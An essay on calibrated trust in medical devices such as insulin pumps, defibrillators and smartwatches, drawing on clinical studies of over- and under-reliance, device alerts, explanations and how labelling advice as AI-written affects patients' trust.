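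Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, share the worry that calling a technology trustworthy is a category mistake. But they point out that people say they trust a bridge, and suggest that this is indirect trust in its designers and builders.

C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). He argues that people can trust objects directly, as a climber trusts her rope when she stops asking whether it will hold. This describes someone sleeping with a pump on very well. Baier's account is more useful when something goes wrong. If a patch stops transmitting without alerting its wearer, the company that knew about the limit has let him down, and it would be odd for him to resent the patch.

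### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They wanted designers to aim for trust that matches what the automation can do, which they called calibration, rather than simply more trust.

Users can rely on a device too much or too little. Someone with high blood pressure may skip a check-up because her watch has never notified her, even though the software misses many cases. An insulin pump user may give herself extra insulin as soon as her glucose rises, when the pump is already responding.

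Lee and See added two finer requirements. Trust has good resolution if it changes when capability changes. The trade newsletter Close Concerns describes a comparison of young people who rarely gave mealtime doses, in which Control-IQ users spent 22% of the time with glucose above 250 mg/dl and similar Omnipod 5 users spent 29%. A wearer who switches between these pumps should therefore change her expectations. Trust has good specificity if it applies to a particular function or moment. For example, a Control-IQ wearer can expect automatic correction doses in the afternoon but not during Sleep Activity.

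### Learning to leave the pump alone

Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025), in *What training and support do people need to make optimal use*, interviewed 22 adults in Scotland who had used Control-IQ for 6 to 12 months. Many described better sleep and less mental work, but some found it hard to stop intervening. One "really did fight the machine for a good couple of months" because it was acting without her. Others gave themselves correction doses without thinking, out of decades of habit. Research nurses encouraged participants to trust the system, and several found this helpful.

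The advice was only partly right. Most participants needed repeated changes to their settings before the system worked well. One person's glucose control got worse after she transferred her old settings to the new system. She assumed the problem would pass until staff reviewed her data and found errors in several of those settings. Doubt would have been justified in her case, and patience would have prolonged the problem. A wearer who sees only a rising glucose curve cannot easily tell whether the algorithm is being cautious or a setting is wrong.

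Confidence usually grows with experience. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a study of a system that needs no mealtime doses from the wearer, everyone interviewed had managed to hand over control within eight weeks. They had volunteered for a trial, so people with stronger doubts may have stayed away. The adolescents in *Adjustment experiences of adolescents living with well-controlled type 1 diabetes* also struggled with trust at first. Charlotte, who was 16, used to check the readings by pricking her finger, but came to believe that the device had proved itself "perfect". However, finger pricks are also how a wearer would discover a sensor fault like the one in Abbott's recall.

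Usage data cover far more people. The 4,120 users in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* spent 94% of their time in automatic mode. On average, they chose to leave automatic mode about once every two weeks, and the system ended it nearly as often. Another system, CamAPS FX, lets wearers push the algorithm towards more insulin ("Boost") or less ("Ease-off"). *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. Their glucose averaged 229 mg/dl when they started Boost and 114 when they started Ease-off, so they mostly seem to have adjusted insulin in a sensible direction.

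Glucose was below 70 mg/dl for a median of 0.0% of the time during Boost, compared with 2.1% at other times. But the Boost figure may leave out low glucose that Boost itself causes. Wearers start Boost when glucose is high, and insulin works for hours, so glucose may not fall too low until after the Boost period has ended.

Such data show reliance but not the attitude behind it. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 people took about 90% of their doses exactly as the calculator recommended. They may have checked each dose and agreed with it, or accepted it without checking.

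### When makers ask for trust

Makers have an interest in showing that their systems can handle missed mealtime doses. Medtronic's *Study showed MiniMed™ 780G system achieved ADA-recommended time-in-range goals* (2026) reports that users with recommended settings kept their glucose in the target range 76.3% of the time on days when they missed a mealtime dose. A Tandem analyst's poster, summarised in EMJ's *What Happens When People Don’t Bolus for Extended Periods of Time*, found more time in range on days when wearers gave no doses themselves. People may skip doses on days when they eat little, so this result does not show that skipping them helps.

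*Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* reports that young people on a hybrid closed loop began with 5.5 insulin doses for carbohydrates a day. Over 48 months, this fell by one to two doses a day, and their time in the target glucose range also fell. They may have come to rely on the pump to cover their meals, but outdated settings or poor carbohydrate estimates could also explain part of the decline.

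According to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #4 Highlights* (2026), MiniMed reported at a diabetes technology conference that users who set their low-glucose alert at 50 to 60 mg/dl had the most time in range, and it asked users to "trust the system". Perhaps people who rarely have low glucose choose lower alerts, in which case the alerts did not cause the good results. Lower alerts also give users less warning. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dl a minute, an alert at 60 sounds only three minutes before glucose reaches 54, and an alert at 50 sounds after that.

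Experts sometimes recommend working around an algorithm. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian expert statement, suggests entering 10–70% more carbohydrate than planned when the MiniMed algorithm would otherwise reduce a mealtime dose too much, but it advises against relying on this method with Control-IQ. ADCES warns MiniMed wearers in general against entering fake carbohydrates, so how far a wearer should trust the same pump can change when she becomes pregnant.

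### After a defibrillator shock

An appropriate shock is good evidence that a defibrillator works, but it can leave the wearer afraid of the next one. In a large trial of defibrillators for heart failure, Daniel Mark and colleagues (2008) found that patients who had received a shock in the month before an assessment reported a worse quality of life in several respects.

In 2017, Perini and colleagues analysed 1,268 patients from MADIT-RIT, a trial that compared defibrillator settings. Patients who had two or more shocks in the first nine months were more anxious about the device than those who had one or none, whether the shocks were appropriate or inappropriate. This may be because wearers often cannot tell the two kinds apart until a clinician reads the device's record. Some wearers also feel "phantom shocks", and only the record shows that the device gave none.

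Distress after a shock is therefore a poor measure of distrust, because a wearer can be confident that the device will save her life and still dread its shocks. For a patient frightened by unnecessary shocks, changing the settings may also help more than reassurance, since the fear is partly justified.

### Worry and reassurance from watches

Irregular rhythm notifications raise a similar difficulty, because worry may be a reasonable response to them. In *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being*, Rosman and colleagues (2024) compared 83 wearable users with 89 non-users, all of whom had atrial fibrillation. The users were more preoccupied with their symptoms. Over nine months they also had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to treat the arrhythmia. A fifth of the users became anxious after notifications and always contacted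 their doctors. According to Healio (2024), most users nevertheless said the device helped them feel safe.

The study was retrospective, so the watches may not have caused the difference. Worried patients may be more likely to buy a watch. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life* found that symptom preoccupation is common in people with atrial fibrillation and linked to their use of health care.

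Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (2023), in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, studied 80 stroke survivors over 14 days. The ten who received false alerts did not become significantly more anxious than the others, but their ratings of their physical health fell by 7.5 points relative to the others' ratings. They also became less confident about managing their symptoms, so a false alert may reduce people's trust in themselves as well as in the watch. These results are uncertain because the group was very small and the analysis did not adjust for other differences. Extra heartbeats, which caused some of the alerts, could also have made people feel unwell.

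Effects may differ between groups. In the same research project, *Income in Relation to Psychosocial Factors Among Stroke Survivors using Smartwatches* found that anxiety rose in 33 low-income participants compared with 62 with higher incomes. *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* found no difference in anxiety between people who had owned a smartwatch before and those who had not.

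Better evidence on screening comes from a trial that randomly assigned 6,004 people to an implanted heart monitor or usual care. *The impact of screening-detected atrial fibrillation and associated outcomes* concludes that screening did not impair quality of life. But clinic staff read the recordings in that trial. A watch notifies the wearer directly, perhaps at night with nobody to ask, and this difference may matter as much as the device's accuracy.

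Wearers also rely on watches for more than the instructions allow. Patients in *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* used them to "self-diagnose" episodes and decide what to change in their lives. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* quotes the Apple Watch's package insert, which warns against diagnosing or treating an arrhythmia based only on the app's result. One interviewed patient used the watch to confirm symptoms he already felt, then considered drinking less alcohol and coffee. His reliance was modest because he also had his symptoms to go on and the change was low-risk.

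### Does knowing more help?

Lee and See argued that people base their trust in a system on its performance, how it works and the purpose its designers had in mind. Explanations mostly concern how it works. Hallowell and colleagues discuss a survey in which doctors were more willing to follow a hypothetical risk calculator when they understood its output and could explain it to patients. They object that a doctor may follow a recommendation without trusting the tool. The survey also could not show whether the doctors would have followed bad advice less often.

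Experiments outside medicine suggest that explanations might not have helped. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Showing people how a simple model worked helped them predict its output, but did not make them follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. It also made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. The experiments with clinicians and biased X-ray models gave little more support for explanations.

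Knowing what a device is doing now may be more useful than knowing how its algorithm works. In *Obviously, Nothing’s Gonna Happen in Five Minutes*, a young Control-IQ wearer describes checking a small diamond on the pump's screen before a snack. Orange means the pump is reducing background insulin, and red means the pump has stopped delivering it. She uses the colour to decide whether to enter the carbohydrates, without needing to know how the algorithm makes its prediction. This is one person's routine and does not prove that the display improves glucose control.

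Knowing how a device works does not always bring peace of mind either. In *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease*, Sofia, who uses a self-built insulin loop, says the settings she made herself give her a sense of security, but she also constantly picks up her phone to look at the data.

Telling patients that AI is involved can lower their trust without making it better calibrated. In 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI system or both. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 1,455 people who rated replies to patients' messages. Participants slightly preferred replies drafted by AI, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved.

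These results do not justify concealing who wrote a message, because a wearer who believes that a cardiologist wrote it may expect the cardiologist to know about her symptoms. Satisfaction ratings do not measure that mistake, and a label that only mentions "AI" may not correct it.

### Confidence that passes from one party to another

Hallowell and colleagues interviewed 20 people who develop or work with software that recognises rare diseases from photographs of faces. The interviewees distinguished trust in the tool from trust between people. Patients would have to trust the clinicians who use it, and clinicians would have to trust its developers. This chain of trust also includes the regulator. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 people in the UK thought responsibility for dealing with harm from medical AI was shared but lay mainly with regulators.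 A buyer who shares this view might assume that a regulator has checked a wellness score.

Distrust of AI can also extend to the doctors who use it. In a 2025 experiment, Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictional doctors. Participants considered a doctor less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the advertisement mentioned that the doctor used AI, even for administration.

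Wearers who trust a brand can end up trusting a company they don't know. In November 2026, Apple launched a study of how people use conversational health AI and planned to recruit 200,000 participants, according to Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*. The start-up OpenEvidence provides the underlying clinical AI. A participant who believes an answer because she trusts Apple's hardware is relying on OpenEvidence's model, and years of accurate heart rate readings are not evidence that the model is accurate.

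Trust in a clinician can extend to a watch in the same way. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* describes the Dutch EQUAL trial, which compared standard care with Apple Watch monitoring in 437 people aged 65 or over. Participants recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or received a notification. Two specially trained nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and discussed suspected arrhythmias with a cardiologist. Of the 37 people whose recordings were first labelled as atrial fibrillation, 20 had it, so the review protected many of the others from a wrong diagnosis. Emergency visits were less frequent with the watch (5.9%) than with standard care (8.3%), but the difference could be due to chance.

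Suppose a participant later buys the same model for herself. She has palpitations on a Friday evening and records an ECG, as she did in the trial. The watch works as before, but no nurse will look at the recording on Saturday unless she has arranged for that. If she waits for a call, she may be wrongly expecting a nurse to review the recording, even though her trust in the watch may match its reliability.

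The patients interviewed for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* did not consider remote monitoring essential, but it could reassure them when the algorithm found something abnormal. A mistaken belief about who is watching would also matter most then. Researchers would not detect that mistake by surveying wearers only on whether they trust their watch. They would have to ask wearers who they think sees a recording, how soon, and who will contact them if it looks dangerous, then compare the answers with what the service does.
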